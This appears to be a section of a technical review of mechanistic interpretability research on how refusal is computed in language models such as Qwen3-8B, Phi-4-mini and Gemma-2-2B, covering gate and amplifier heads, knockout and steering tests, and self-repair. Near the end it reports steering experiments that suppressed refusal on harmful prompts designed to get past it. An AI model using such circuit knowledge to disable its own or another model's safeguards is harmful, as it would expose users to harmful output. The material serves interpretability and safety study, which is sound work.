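In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied refusal itself by training on-off masks over attention heads and MLP neurons together, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Their safety alignment circuit contains 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. That is around 30 heads in a model with about a thousand, many more than the handful Frank names in any model. The two counts measure different things, since a mask has to include every component the behaviour needs, while Frank was looking for heads with a particular role.

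### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, developed by researchers at Anthropic in 2025, replace heads with features from a simplified copy of the model's MLP blocks. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept, such as a dangerous chemical or a request for help. Each graph is a network showing how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output for one prompt.

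Such a graph can show what the intermediate steps represent, which a list of heads cannot. For example, it could show whether a signal about harmfulness turns into a signal about refusing between layers 17 and 22, or whether the two run in parallel. But the graph describes a separately trained approximation of the model, and Zou and colleagues object that the approximation's features may not match what the model itself computes, so they worked with the model's own attention heads.

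The graphs can also miss part of what gates and amplifiers do, because the standard method holds every head's attention pattern fixed at what it was on the prompt so that the contributions add up. Heads appear only as fixed channels through which features act on one another. The graph can include a gate's effect if the gate makes a later head copy a stronger signal from the same position, but if the gate changes where the later head attends, the graph takes the new attention pattern as given and has no edge from the gate to represent the change.

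## Testing whether later heads depend on the gate head

Swapping the gate head's activation changes how likely the control answer is, but it doesn't show whether the amplifier heads contribute to that change. A more direct test is to silence the gate head and measure what the later amplifier heads write. If they strengthen a signal from the gate head, they should write less toward refusal when the gate head is silenced.

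### Knocking out the gate

Frank sets the gate's output to zero, lets the model recompute everything after it, and repeats the direct logit attribution for a few chosen heads. If $\Delta_h$ is a head's score on the sensitive prompt minus its score on the control, the result of the test is

$$K_h=\Delta_h^{\text{gate off}}-\Delta_h$$

A negative $K_h$ counts as suppression. Suppose a later head normally scores 0.60 on the sensitive prompt and 0.10 on the control, a difference of 0.50. With the gate off, it scores 0.48 and 0.08, so the difference shrinks to 0.40 and $K_h$ is −0.10. Scores of 0.60 and 0.20 with the gate off would give the same $K_h$, even though the head would write as much toward refusal on the sensitive prompt as before. A negative $K_h$ therefore shows only that the contrast between the two prompts has weakened.

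Frank ran the test on 120 pairs per model and resampled the pairs 20,000 times to get the intervals:

| Model and gate | Head | Change with gate off | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, L17.H17 | L22.H7 | −0.0280 | −0.0365 to −0.0199 |
| | L23.H2 | −0.0197 | −0.0275 to −0.0124 |
| | L22.H5 | −0.0057 | −0.0096 to −0.0018 |
| | L22.H4 | −0.0039 | −0.0076 to −0.0003 |
| | L23.H3 | −0.0024 | −0.0047 to −0.0002 |
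| | L22.H6 | +0.0183 | +0.0130 to +0.0238 |
| Phi-4-mini, L13.H7 | L29.H18 | −0.2574 | −0.3393 to −0.1795 |
| | L26.H9 | −0.1921 | −0.3862 to −0.0486 |
| | L26.H11 | −0.1465 | −0.2349 to −0.0674 |
| | L27.H19 | −0.0155 | −0.0627 to +0.0317 |
| | L16.H13 | +0.0602 | +0.0158 to +0.1035 |
| Gemma-2-2B, L13.H2 | L15.H2 | −0.0097 | −0.0117 to −0.0076 |
| | L16.H1 | −0.0049 | −0.0079 to −0.0019 |
| | L15.H7 | +0.0033 | +0.0019 to +0.0048 |
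| | L12.H3 (before the gate) | −0.0010 | −0.0013 to −0.0008 |
| | L8.H3 (before the gate) | +0.0004 | +0.0001 to +0.0008 |

Five of the six later heads in Qwen are suppressed, as are three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. The value for L27.H19 in Phi also fell, but its interval includes zero.

Each interval covers only one head, so testing several heads makes it more likely that at least one interval excludes zero by chance. By a rough calculation, a Bonferroni correction for the number of later heads tested in each model would widen the intervals for L22.H4 and L23.H3 in Qwen and L26.H9 in Phi enough to include zero. This matters most for L22.H4, which Frank counts among Qwen's core amplifiers. The intervals for L22.H7 and L23.H2 would still clearly exclude zero.

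Scores from direct logit attribution add up, so one can sum the changes in Qwen. The five falls come to

$$-0.02803-0.01974-0.00574-0.00388-0.00242=-0.05981$$

and the rise in L22.H6 offsets about 31% of this:

$$-0.05981+0.01830=-0.04151$$

L22.H7 and L23.H2 together account for four fifths of the total fall. That total covers only six of the 576 heads in layers after the gate and none of the MLP blocks, so it doesn't measure the gate's full effect on the output.

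The heads rank differently when their losses are measured as percentages. In version 1 of the paper, L22.H5 had the largest relative loss, 25.8%, although its absolute loss was only a fifth of L22.H7's. L22.H7, Qwen's leading amplifier, lost 16.7%. It kept about 83% of its contribution with the gate off, so most of what it writes must depend on something else.

### Why a fall in output is not yet a gain

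Gain compares what a head writes with the signal it reads, but $K_h$ measures only what it writes. Suppose that removing the gate lowers the refusal signal at L22.H7's input by 0.1 units. The 0.028 fall in what the head writes would then be 0.28 units per unit of lost input. If the input fell by only 0.01 units, the ratio would be 2.8, and the knockout results are compatible with either value.

The gate's own score, −0.041 on sensitive prompts, can't be used as the missing number. Dividing the six heads' net loss of 0.0415 by that score gives a gain of about −1, which would mean the heads turn a push against refusal into a push toward it. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the net loss is a difference between prompts and the gate's score is not.) More plausibly, the later heads convert a write that lies along some other direction, which would be dependence on the gate but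 not amplification.

To get a gain from this experiment, one would measure how much the stream just before layer 22 and the output of L22.H7 each change along the same direction at the same token position.

### Results that don't fit the pattern

Phi's L16.H13 is the hardest head to explain as an amplifier. Frank calls it the model's top amplifier, yet it writes slightly more toward refusal relative to the control when the gate is off. Version 1 reported a 4.5% rise and interpreted it as a sign that the circuit is partly redundant. L16.H13 is a carrier because its direct score is high, but there is no sign that it amplifies anything from L13.H7. It may read the sensitive content from the same earlier components as the gate does.

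The two early heads in Gemma, L12.H3 and L8.H3, reveal a flaw in the measurement. Both write to the residual stream before the gate in layer 13, so silencing the gate cannot change what they write. Their scores still change, and both intervals exclude zero, because direct logit attribution divides each head's output by the size of the final residual stream, which changes when the gate is off. The narrow intervals show only that this effect is consistent.

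The artefact is about 0.001 for L12.H3, a tenth of the fall in L15.H2 and a fifth of the fall in L16.H1, so it probably doesn't explain either fall. But it grows with a head's score, so one can't subtract the same amount from every head. If the final stream shrank by 4.3% on both prompts, every score would rise by about 4.5%, which would add almost nothing to a head that scores 0.02 but 0.06 to one that scores 1.34. The artefact could therefore account for the whole rise in Phi's L16.H13. In that case, the falls in Phi's other heads would be larger than they appear, because the shrinking stream would have raised their scores too. Repeating the calculation with the size of the final stream fixed at its value from the unmodified run would show whether the artefact explains the rise.

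Version 1 counted the two early Gemma heads as amplifiers and reported that three of the five amplifiers were suppressed. One of those three must have been L12.H3. Version 6 lists both early heads but leaves them out of the count.

Version 1 also reported that knocking out the gate did not affect L31.H3, the head with the highest output attribution in its analysis of Qwen. The gate may therefore influence the amplifiers in layers 22 and 23 but have little control over the refusal signal at the output. Version 6's knockout results do not include L31.H3.

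### Is the gate special?

Removing any head might disturb later ones a little. As a control, Frank knocked out ten randomly chosen heads in layers 13 to 19 of Qwen. These knockouts suppressed the later heads by 3.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points and a maximum of 7.7%, compared with 10.5% when the gate head was knocked out.

The gate clearly does more than a typical head at that depth, but the control was small, with only 20 pairs, and Frank describes it as exploratory. None of the ten heads drawn at random matched the gate, but at 95% confidence, up to about a quarter of the 223 other heads in layers 13 to 19 could still have an effect as large. The control also didn't match heads by output size. Silencing a head with large outputs disturbs later layers more, whatever the head's role, so a stricter comparison would use heads whose outputs are as large as the gate's.

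### Detection heads and refusal heads in six models

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng ran independent tests of the same kind on a group of detection heads instead of one gate. To find these heads, they used pairs of prompts that differ in only a few tokens, such as one harmful word, and selected the heads whose attention from the last token to those positions increases most when the harmful word is present. The selection is independent of the result because it uses neither a refusal direction nor any effect on later heads.

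In the first experiment, the researchers zeroed the top 1%, 3% and 5% of detection heads and measured how much the refusal heads still wrote along the refusal direction. They did the same for 1%, 2% and 3% of what they call safety neurons, the MLP neurons that write most strongly along that direction while the model answers. As a baseline, they removed equal numbers of random heads or neurons and averaged the results over ten draws. Random removal barely affected the refusal heads' output along the refusal direction. Removing detection heads lowered that output sharply in all six models, and removing safety neurons lowered it even more.

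The result for neurons supports the finding that MLP blocks carry much of an added refusal vector, and it suggests that a chain of attention heads alone is incomplete. But random neurons are a weak baseline because most of them write little along the refusal direction, while safety neurons are defined by their large writes along it. A comparison with neurons that write just as strongly along other directions would show whether the refusal heads depend specifically on this signal.

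Chu, Sun and Weng note that removal might not distinguish a real pathway from two groups of heads that share an upstream cause. In fact, removal deals with that worry, since silencing the detection heads cannot change anything that comes before them. The greater risk is that zeroing dozens of heads puts the model in a state that no real prompt produces. Their second experiment avoids this by swapping the detection heads' outputs between paired harmful and neutral prompts. With $R$ for the refusal heads' contribution, they report how much of the normal gap each swap explains:

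$$\text{forward}=\frac{R_{\text{harm}}-R_{\text{harm}\leftarrow\text{neutral}}}{R_{\text{harm}}-R_{\text{neutral}}},\qquad\text{backward}=\frac{R_{\text{neutral}\leftarrow\text{harm}}-R_{\text{neutral}}}{R_{\text{harm}}-R_{\text{neutral}}}$$

| Model | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
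| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

The backward share is larger than the forward share in every model. If the refusal heads responded linearly, the two shares would be equal, so something between the swap and the measurement must be nonlinear. One possibility is that the refusal heads saturate. Suppose their response equals the total signal they receive, up to a maximum of 1. If the detection heads supply 0.6 on a harmful prompt and other components supply 0.8, the response is 1. Removing the detection heads' signal lowers the response to 0.8, a forward share of 20%. Adding it to a neutral run with no other signal raises the response to 0.6, a backward share of 60%. These figures are close to those for Qwen3-4B. With saturation, detection heads can drive refusal heads strongly even if other components can largely replace them when a prompt is plainly harmful.

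The meaning of the percentages depends on which layers the researchers froze during the swap. They write that they held "all other computation fixed" and, later, everything upstream, but neither description makes clear whether the layers between the detection heads and the refusal heads could recompute. If those layers were frozen, the percentages measure only the direct route from one group of heads to the other, so the safety neurons in between could not have passed on any of the effect, and 30% would be striking. If the layers recomputed, the percentages include every route, much as Frank's knockout does, and 30% would be modest.

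Llama 3 is the exception. Zeroing its detection heads lowers the refusal heads' output, but swapping in the detection heads' output from a neutral prompt hardly does. Zeroing a head removes everything it writes, including the part that is the same on every prompt, while a swap changes only the part that differs between the two prompts. Llama 3's refusal heads may therefore depend mostly on the part that stays the same. The normal gap between harmful and neutral prompts is also much smaller in Llama 3 than in the other models, so effects measured as a percentage of that gap are less reliable. The researchers suggest that the pathway in this model is more diffuse or that part of the signal bypasses it.

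### How self-repair can hide or imitate dependence

When a component is knocked out, other components often make up for part of the loss, which makes the result harder to interpret. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect. For example, when Wang and colleagues removed the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads partly compensated.

It also happens in refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break the residual stream down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They looked for sets of features whose removal stops the model from refusing. Many of the features in these sets (77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma) were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Removing only the active features stopped refusals on 372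 prompts in Llama instead of about 600, and on 103 in Gemma instead of about 280.

Their explanation is that the silent features switch on once the active ones are gone. When they removed only the active features in Llama, 74% of the silent ones became active on system tokens, nearly always on the token that marks the beginning of the text. Some of this activity may be unrelated to refusal. About 31% of the newly active Llama features had descriptions that mention punctuation or programming syntax, and removing many features at once may disturb the model and activate unrelated ones. In Gemma, however, forcing the silent features to high values made the model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of meditation, so at least some of them can produce refusal.

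Prakash and colleagues also tested whether two groups of refusal features depend on each other. The first group came from the search just described, and a statistical model of pairwise interactions had linked the second group to the first. In Llama, removing the second group switched off 12% of the active features in the first and weakened the rest by 81% on average. Removing the first group switched off 10% of the second and weakened activation by 32%. In Gemma, the dependence was almost entirely one-way. Removing the first group switched off all of the second, but removing the second switched off only 3% of the first. Refusal components therefore don't have to depend on each other in a single chain from trigger to amplifier.

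Self-repair can make a later head look less dependent on the gate than it is. Suppose L22.H7 reads 2 units of refusal signal, 1 of them from the gate, and writes in proportion to what it reads. Removing the gate should then halve its output. But if a backup component supplies 0.8 units when the gate is removed, the output falls by only 10%.

A knockout can also wrongly suggest that a head amplifies the gate's signal. Suppose L22.H7 cannot read the gate's output, but the gate normally suppresses a counter-refusal head in layer 20. With the gate off, that head removes 0.4 of the 2 units, and L22.H7 writes 20% less. Turning off the gate caused this drop, but L22.H7 had no signal from the gate to amplify.

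A head that rises after a knockout, such as Qwen's L22.H6, is especially hard to interpret. It might be a backup that starts to write toward refusal, or a counter-refusal head that normally opposes the gate's effect and now has less to oppose. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes heads of the second kind in GPT-2 small. When earlier heads predict a word that has already appeared in the text, these heads attend to that word and lower its logit. When the researchers removed the heads that copy the right name, the suppressing heads suppressed it less, so its logit fell less than expected.

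To see how much each later head contributed to this recovery, they compared its logit contribution before the removal, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$:

$$\text{share}_c=\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}$$

The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. On a plot of $y_c$ against $x_c$, any head above the diagonal contributes to the recovery. A suppressing head lies far to the left because it starts with a strongly negative contribution, whereas a backup head does not. The same plot for Qwen would show whether L22.H6 normally writes against refusal. Version 1 of Frank's paper called it a counter-routing head because of its rise, but the rise alone doesn't establish that.

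*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) extends this idea and tests it in four chat models and GPT-2 small. It argues that some apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present. It also treats the usual ways of removing a component (replacing its output with zero, its average, or its output on another prompt) as different doses of one intervention. Zeroing therefore measures a later head's response at only one dose, which may not predict its response to a milder change.

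Cutting only the direct route between two heads helps to distinguish the cases further. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares this with full removal for heads that retrieve information from earlier text. Backup heads contributed more after full removal, but their contribution barely changed or fell slightly when they lost only their direct input from the retrieval heads, so they must have been responding to some wider consequence of the removal. Copy-suppression heads, in contrast, contributed more when the researchers cut only the direct route. If L22.H6's contribution still rose after it lost only its direct input from L17.H17, it would be reading the gate head's output and counteracting it.

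McDougall and colleagues used a narrower swap to show that the suppressing heads depend on the name-copying heads. They replaced only the input that the suppressing heads receive from the name-copying heads, using activations from sentences with unrelated names. The suppressing heads then attended almost equally to the two names in the sentence. The remaining difference was 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other, so nearly all of their preference came through that input. No refusal head has shown such complete dependence on a gate head.

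### Turning the gate up and down

Knockout and interchange each compare two states. To find out how strongly a later head responds, one can multiply the gate's write by a factor $s$ and record the head's output at several settings. A factor of 0 is the knockout, 1 is the normal run, and 2 doubles the write. If $x(s)$ is the refusal signal the later head reads and $y(s)$ is what it writes along the same direction, the slope

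$$\frac{y(s_2)-y(s_1)}{x(s_2)-x(s_1)}$$

gives the extra amount written per extra unit read.

Natural variation between prompts might seem to provide such a slope without any intervention. Chu, Sun and Weng measured how much detection heads and refusal heads write along the refusal direction for five kinds of input. The first figure in each cell is for detection heads and the second for refusal heads:

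| Input | Llama 2 7B | Guanaco 7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.065 / 0.235 | 0.112 / 0.425 | 0.276 / 0.976 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 0.017 / 0.145 | 0.038 / 0.173 | 0.082 / 0.356 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.020 / 0.148 | 0.027 / 0.140 | 0.049 / 0.259 |
| Hard general-knowledge questions | 0.014 / 0.119 | 0.009 / 0.096 | 0.033 / 0.066 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.006 / 0.117 | 0.010 / 0.084 | 0.019 / −0.054 |

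In Qwen3-4B, the detection heads' signal is 0.227 higher on harmful prompts than on neutral ones, and the refusal heads' signal is 0.717 higher, a ratio of 3.2. The ratio is 1.9 in Llama 2 and 3.4 in Guanaco. These ratios are consistent with amplification, but the refusal heads may instead be responding to other parts of the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, the ratio is about 10 for the change from mathematics problems to neutral prompts. If the detection heads alone drove the refusal heads, the refusal signal would have to rise far more steeply with the detection signal when the detection signal is low than when it is high. More likely, the refusal heads have other inputs that also vary between kinds of prompt.

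Scaling the gate's write while leaving the prompt alone removes that ambiguity. In the following example, a later head reads 1 unit of refusal signal from elsewhere and $s$ units from the gate:

| Later head | Writes at $s=0$ | Writes at $s=1$ | Writes at $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Saturating | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Constant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the normal run, all three heads read 2 units and write 0.8, a gain of 0.4. The knockout distinguishes the constant head from the other two. Only the third setting distinguishes the proportional head, which would write more if the gate's signal were stronger, from the saturating head, which already writes as much as it can.

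This test follows an earlier experiment by McDougall and colleagues. They took the output of one name-copying head, L9H9, and added it at various strengths to a copy of the residual stream. The later suppressing heads computed their queries from this copy and everything else from the original stream, so only their attention could change. As the added signal grew, these heads attended more to the name that L9H9 was copying. The slope of attention against signal strength stayed positive whether they added the signal before or after normalisation, and whether or not they froze the normalisation.

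They then split L9H9's output into the part along the name's unembedding vector and the part perpendicular to it. The suppressing heads responded to the first part alone. The backup heads showed no consistent trend, although they were expected to attend less to the name as this part grew. A flat slope can therefore mean that the experimenter scaled the wrong part of the signal. For refusal, this is a reason to scale the gate head's whole output first, and then only the part along a chosen refusal direction.

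An amplifier test should also feed the scaled signal into the later head's queries, keys and values, and record the head's output as well as its attention. Cheng and colleagues found that an added refusal vector acts mostly through the values. Ideally, $s$ would stay within the range over which the gate's output varies on real prompts, since a head's response to ten times the normal signal may not reflect its usual behaviour. Chu, Sun and Weng multiplied the detection heads' output weights by factors of two to four, but they scored the models' answers, not the refusal heads' response.

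## Measuring the refusal signal layer by layer

If amplifier heads strengthen refusal, the refusal signal should grow in the layers after the gate. Plots of refusal against depth often seem to show this growth, but the curves can represent what each layer adds, what has accumulated in the residual stream so far, or what changes when a layer's contribution is removed.

### Three profiles

Let $x_\ell$ be the stream that enters layer $\ell$ at the last prompt token, $w_\ell=a_\ell+m_\ell$ the sum of that layer's attention and MLP writes, and $\hat r$ a fixed refusal direction. The fresh-write profile $f_\ell$ and the accumulated profile $s_\ell$ are

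$$f_\ell=w_\ell\cdot\hat r,\qquad s_\ell=x_\ell\cdot\hat r=s_0+\sum_{k<\ell}f_k$$

The causal profile needs another run of the model for each layer, in which that layer adds nothing and every later layer recomputes. If $S$ is the refusal signal at the end of the model, the causal effect of layer $\ell$ is

$$C_\ell=S-S^{(\ell\text{ skipped})}$$

For a matched pair, one computes each quantity on both prompts and takes the difference.

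Consider a model with four layers. Layer 1 detects sensitive content and writes 2 units toward refusal, and layer 2 writes nothing. Layer 3 adds half of whatever signal it reads, while layer 4 adds 1 unit regardless. Leaving normalisation aside, the profiles are:

| Layer | Fresh write | Signal after the layer | Loss if skipped | Fresh write without layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | |
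| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The accumulated signal rises by 1 unit in layer 3 and by another unit in layer 4. The two layers also match in the other two profiles, although only layer 3 amplifies anything. The only sign of amplification is that skipping layer 1 lowers the signal by 3 units when layer 1 wrote only 2, so some later layer must build on what it wrote. That layer can be identified from the last column, which lists what the later layers write when layer 1 is skipped.

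Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this kind of dependence between layers. They skipped layer $k$ and computed the relative change in what each later layer $\ell$ wrote:

$$D_{k\to\ell}=\frac{\lVert w_\ell-\bar w_\ell\rVert}{\lVert w_\ell\rVert}$$

Here $\bar w_\ell$ is the write in the run without layer $k$. On ten school mathematics problems, skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed later writes much less than skipping one in the first half. Skipping a late layer still affected the output about as much, so the late layers seem to work mostly in parallel. If refusal follows the same pattern, the second half of a model contains many carriers and few amplifiers. Qwen3-8B's amplifiers, in layers 22 and 23 of 36, would then be exceptions.

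The measure $D$ ignores direction, so a layer whose write shifted away from refusal would score as high as one that wrote more strongly toward it. Replacing the numerator with $(w_\ell-\bar w_\ell)\cdot\hat r$ would fix this. Csordás and colleagues also tested direct effects by subtracting layer $k$'s write from the input to layer $\ell$ while leaving the layers in between unchanged. The same test on refusal would show whether layer 22 in Qwen depends directly on layer 17's write.

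### Why raw size misleads

The residual stream gets longer with depth even if no layer strengthens anything in particular. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. If every layer writes an independent random vector of length 1, the cross terms average to zero and the squared lengths add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x_L\rVert^2\right]=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert w_\ell\rVert^2\right]=L$$

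The stream is then about 3 units long after 9 layers and 6 after 36. Even a perpendicular write makes the stream longer, so only writes that consistently oppose the existing stream could prevent this growth, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out.

Csordás and colleagues found that the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B grew faster than the outputs the layers added to it. The size of each layer's output relative to the stream stayed fairly constant through the first half of the model, then dropped sharply near the middle, most of all in the attention layers, and rose again only in the last few layers.

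This growth can inflate a projection onto any direction. In Frank's Qwen data, harmless control prompts score 7.3 along a direction for sensitive content at layer 17. A larger set of controls scored 110.5 at layer 35, according to version 1 of the paper, but this does not mean those prompts were 15 times more sensitive. Even after subtracting the control scores, the difference between sensitive and harmless prompts can grow simply because everything in the stream is larger.

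What a later block computes depends on the direction of the stream far more than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes, so a measure of what later heads can read should compare the signal with the stream around it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, do this by dividing each layer's difference of means by the average length of the activations there:

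$$\tilde r_\ell=\frac{r_\ell}{\mu_\ell},\qquad \mu_\ell=\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{i\in\text{harmful}}\lVert x_{\ell,i}\rVert+\sum_{i\in\text{harmless}}\lVert x_{\ell,i}\rVert\right)$$

Suppose the difference of means has length 4 at layer 10, where the average activation has length 20, and length 8 at layer 20, where the average activation has length 50. The raw signal doubles between these layers, but the normalised signal falls from 4/20 = 0.20 to 8/50 = 0.16.

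For a positive signal along a fixed direction, the normalised value rises in a layer only if

$$\frac{f_\ell}{s_\ell}>\frac{\lVert x_{\ell+1}\rVert}{\lVert x_\ell\rVert}-1$$

The left side is the layer's gain, and the right side is the stream's growth rate. If a layer increases the refusal signal by 5% while the whole stream grows by 8%, the signal becomes weaker relative to the stream.

Direct logit attribution instead divides every write by the length of the final stream. Suppose the stream is 50 units long after layer 17 and 400 units long at the end. A write of 1 unit in layer 17 is 2% of the stream that layer 18 receives, but only 0.25% of the final stream. The smaller figure is right for the write's direct effect on the logits, but it greatly understates the write's relative size in layer 18's input.

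Nguyen and colleagues used the normalised profile on three versions of Qwen3-8B that they had fine-tuned. It peaked in layers 22 to 30 and then declined in two versions, and rose gradually in the third. That range includes layers 22 and 23, where Frank's amplifiers are, although Frank studied a different version of the model. Because the profile uses each layer's own difference of means, a peak could come from a new difference between the prompts rather than growth of the earlier one.

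Their causal profile peaked later. To measure it, they replaced the residual stream at one layer with the stream from the other kind of prompt and recorded the effect on refusal. This test would be expected to peak late even if the late layers computed nothing new, because a later swap carries over everything the earlier layers have written and leaves fewer layers to change the result. A swap after the last layer reproduces the other run's next-token prediction exactly if it covers the position where the answer begins. The increase from one layer to the next would therefore be more informative than the height of the curve.

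### The profile of Qwen3-8B

Frank places the first stage, detection, in layers 15 and 16. The signal there depends on context as well as keywords. In version 1's exploratory set of 17 prompts, the same politically significant keyword gave layer-16 scores from 6.2 in a question about tourism to 8.2 in an openly political one. The score alone did not determine whether the model refused, since one prompt with a score of 8.19 received a factual answer and another with 7.76 led to a refusal.

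The gate writes next, in layer 17. Version 1 reported a cluster of large new writes in layers 22 and 23. These two layers contained 13 of the 20 heads with the highest direct scores on the discovery pairs, but the cluster alone doesn't show that these heads depend on the gate.

To see when refusal becomes visible as words, Frank used the logit lens. This technique applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

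$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}\left(\text{Norm}(x_\ell)\,W_U\right)$$

Refusal tokens first appear at layer 24, on 7% of the 120 sensitive prompts (about 8), and reach 17% (about 20) at layers 34 and 35. Automated labelling counted only nine prompts as outright refusals. A refusal token can be likely without the answer becoming a refusal, but the automated labels may also be too strict. In a separate run with 120 prompts, one human rater marked 22 answers as refusals and another marked 44.

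Layer 24 comes just after the amplifiers, which fits the idea that they build up a signal for later carriers to turn into words. But other predictions may become readable at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems unrelated to refusal, the logit lens began to approach Llama 3.1 70B's final prediction around the middle of the network. It would be useful to check at which layer in Qwen the opening words of ordinary answers first appear on the control prompts. If that is also layer 24, the timing is only weak evidence about the amplifiers.

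Frank also compared the layers' direct scores at the last prompt token and the first generated token. On 24 matched pairs, the two profiles overlap. Frank concluded in version 1 that the model's response is determined before generation starts. The overlap is consistent with that conclusion, but it doesn't rule out that later tokens could change the outcome.

### Why a falling rank does not show amplification

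Version 1 used changes in the gate's rank as evidence for amplification. The gate, L17.H17, ranked second among the heads that had written by the end of layer 17, but was outside the top 20 at the output. The paper attributed this drop to downstream heads amplifying the gate's signal.

Version 6 calls the method behind the early ranking prefix-restricted attribution. It scores each head $h$ along a fixed sensitive-minus-control direction $v$:

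$$b_h=(w_h^{\text{sensitive}}-w_h^{\text{control}})\cdot v$$

The method averages this score over the pairs and ranks heads by its absolute value, leaving out any head at or after a chosen layer. Moving the cutoff later adds heads to the ranking but doesn't change the scores of those already in it.

Suppose the gate scores 3 and one other early head scores 5, so the gate ranks second. If three later heads score 4, 6 and 7, the gate drops to fifth, though its score is still 3. The drop shows only that some later heads write more along $v$ than the gate does. It would be just as large if those heads had never read the gate's output.

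Frank withdrew the inference in version 6. That version states that the gate's value stays fixed as later heads enter the ranking, and it uses the knockout experiment as evidence of dependence. Part of the fall could also reflect a change of direction, since the rank at the output appears to come from direct logit attribution.

Even the early rank is less distinctive than it sounds, because five of the top 11 heads, including this one, came from layer 17, the last layer before the cutoff. Heads in that layer may write larger vectors than earlier heads, or the fixed direction may match their outputs better.

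### How much the MLP blocks contribute

A profile of whole layers combines the contributions of attention and the MLP blocks. Frank separated the two in Qwen3-8B and attributed about 23% of the direct signal to the MLP blocks on the varied set of 120 pairs. Their share rose to about 61% on prompts about a single topic, possibly because MLP blocks carry topic-specific information that partly averages out over a varied set.

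As with single heads, a direct share doesn't show where the signal came from. If an attention head writes 1 unit and an MLP block reads it and adds 3, the MLP block's direct share is 75%, even if it would have written nothing without the head. Conversely, an attention head may copy something that an earlier MLP block computed.

Frank therefore also intervened on the MLP blocks and measured the signal along a fixed sensitive-minus-control direction. Interchanging the most influential blocks changed that signal by 5.2 to 8.7 units on average, and knocking blocks out changed it by up to about 70. Interchanging the gate changed it by about 2 units.

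The comparison favours the MLP blocks because each is a whole layer's MLP, while the gate is one of 32 heads in its layer. Knocking out an entire block also removes a lot of general processing and changes the length of the residual stream vector. The interchange figures average absolute effects, so increases and decreases on different prompts don't cancel.

Frank split the prompts into two groups by whether the MLP blocks wrote a high or low share of the refusal signal. The gate's average interchange effect was 1.84 in the high-share group and 2.22 in the low-share group, so the MLP pathway seems to operate alongside the gate instead of replacing it.

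*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* offers an independent check with a more clearly defined total. It takes a refusal direction $r^*$ from the accumulated stream at one layer and splits it among the components that wrote to the stream before then:

$$\alpha_c=\frac{r_c\cdot r^*}{\lVert r^*\rVert^2}$$

Here $r_c$ is the average difference between component $c$'s writes on harmful and harmless prompts. When all the activations come from the same position, the fractions for all upstream components add up to 1, so each fraction is that component's share of the accumulated signal.

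The study selected sets of components that could account for most of the direction's effect on refusal. MLP blocks outnumbered attention layers in all four sets, by 7 to 4 in Qwen3-4B and 9 to 2 in Phi-4-mini, although attention layers made the largest individual contributions. The selected components supplied 50 to 63% of the direction, and the rest came from many small contributions outside the sets.

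In Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small, one attention layer 7 to 10 layers before the point of measurement contributed more than many later components. Most of a large accumulated signal can therefore come from an earlier layer whose output persists through later layers with little amplification.

### Fresh and accumulated directions

The accumulated stream sums differences from every earlier layer, and some of these may have little to do with refusal. A direction computed from it can therefore differ from one computed from a single layer's output. Suppose earlier layers have written a difference of $(3,0)$ and the current attention layer adds $(1,2)$, making the accumulated difference $(4,2)$. With both directions scaled to length one, a later head that writes $(0,1)$ scores 0.89 along the current layer's direction but only 0.45 along the accumulated one.

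Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested whether this choice affects behaviour. They estimated a refusal direction either from a layer's fresh output or from the accumulated stream, then added it while the model answered harmful prompts designed to get past refusal. Their main comparison used the transformer Mistral-7B and Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has a recurrent update in place of attention. The size of the added vector was the same in all three conditions for each model, and an automated judge scored 100 answers per condition:

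| Direction estimated from | Vector added to | Harmful answers, Mistral-7B | Harmful answers, Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 15% | 6% |
| Fresh output | Accumulated stream | 23% | 6% |
| Accumulated stream | Accumulated stream | 48% | 100% |

Without any added vector, the rate was 98% in both models. With one added, the rate depended on where the researchers had estimated the vector. Adding it in a different place made no clear difference, since the confidence intervals in the first two rows overlap.

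The 100% in the last row includes useless responses to harmful prompts. Strong pushes along the accumulated direction made Falcon-Mamba's text break down into repetition, which the judge counted as compliance. The accumulated direction could also restore refusal without breaking the text, but only within a narrow range of small pushes. This helps reconcile the result with the work of Arditi and colleagues, who induced refusal with accumulated directions they chose partly for causing little disturbance elsewhere.

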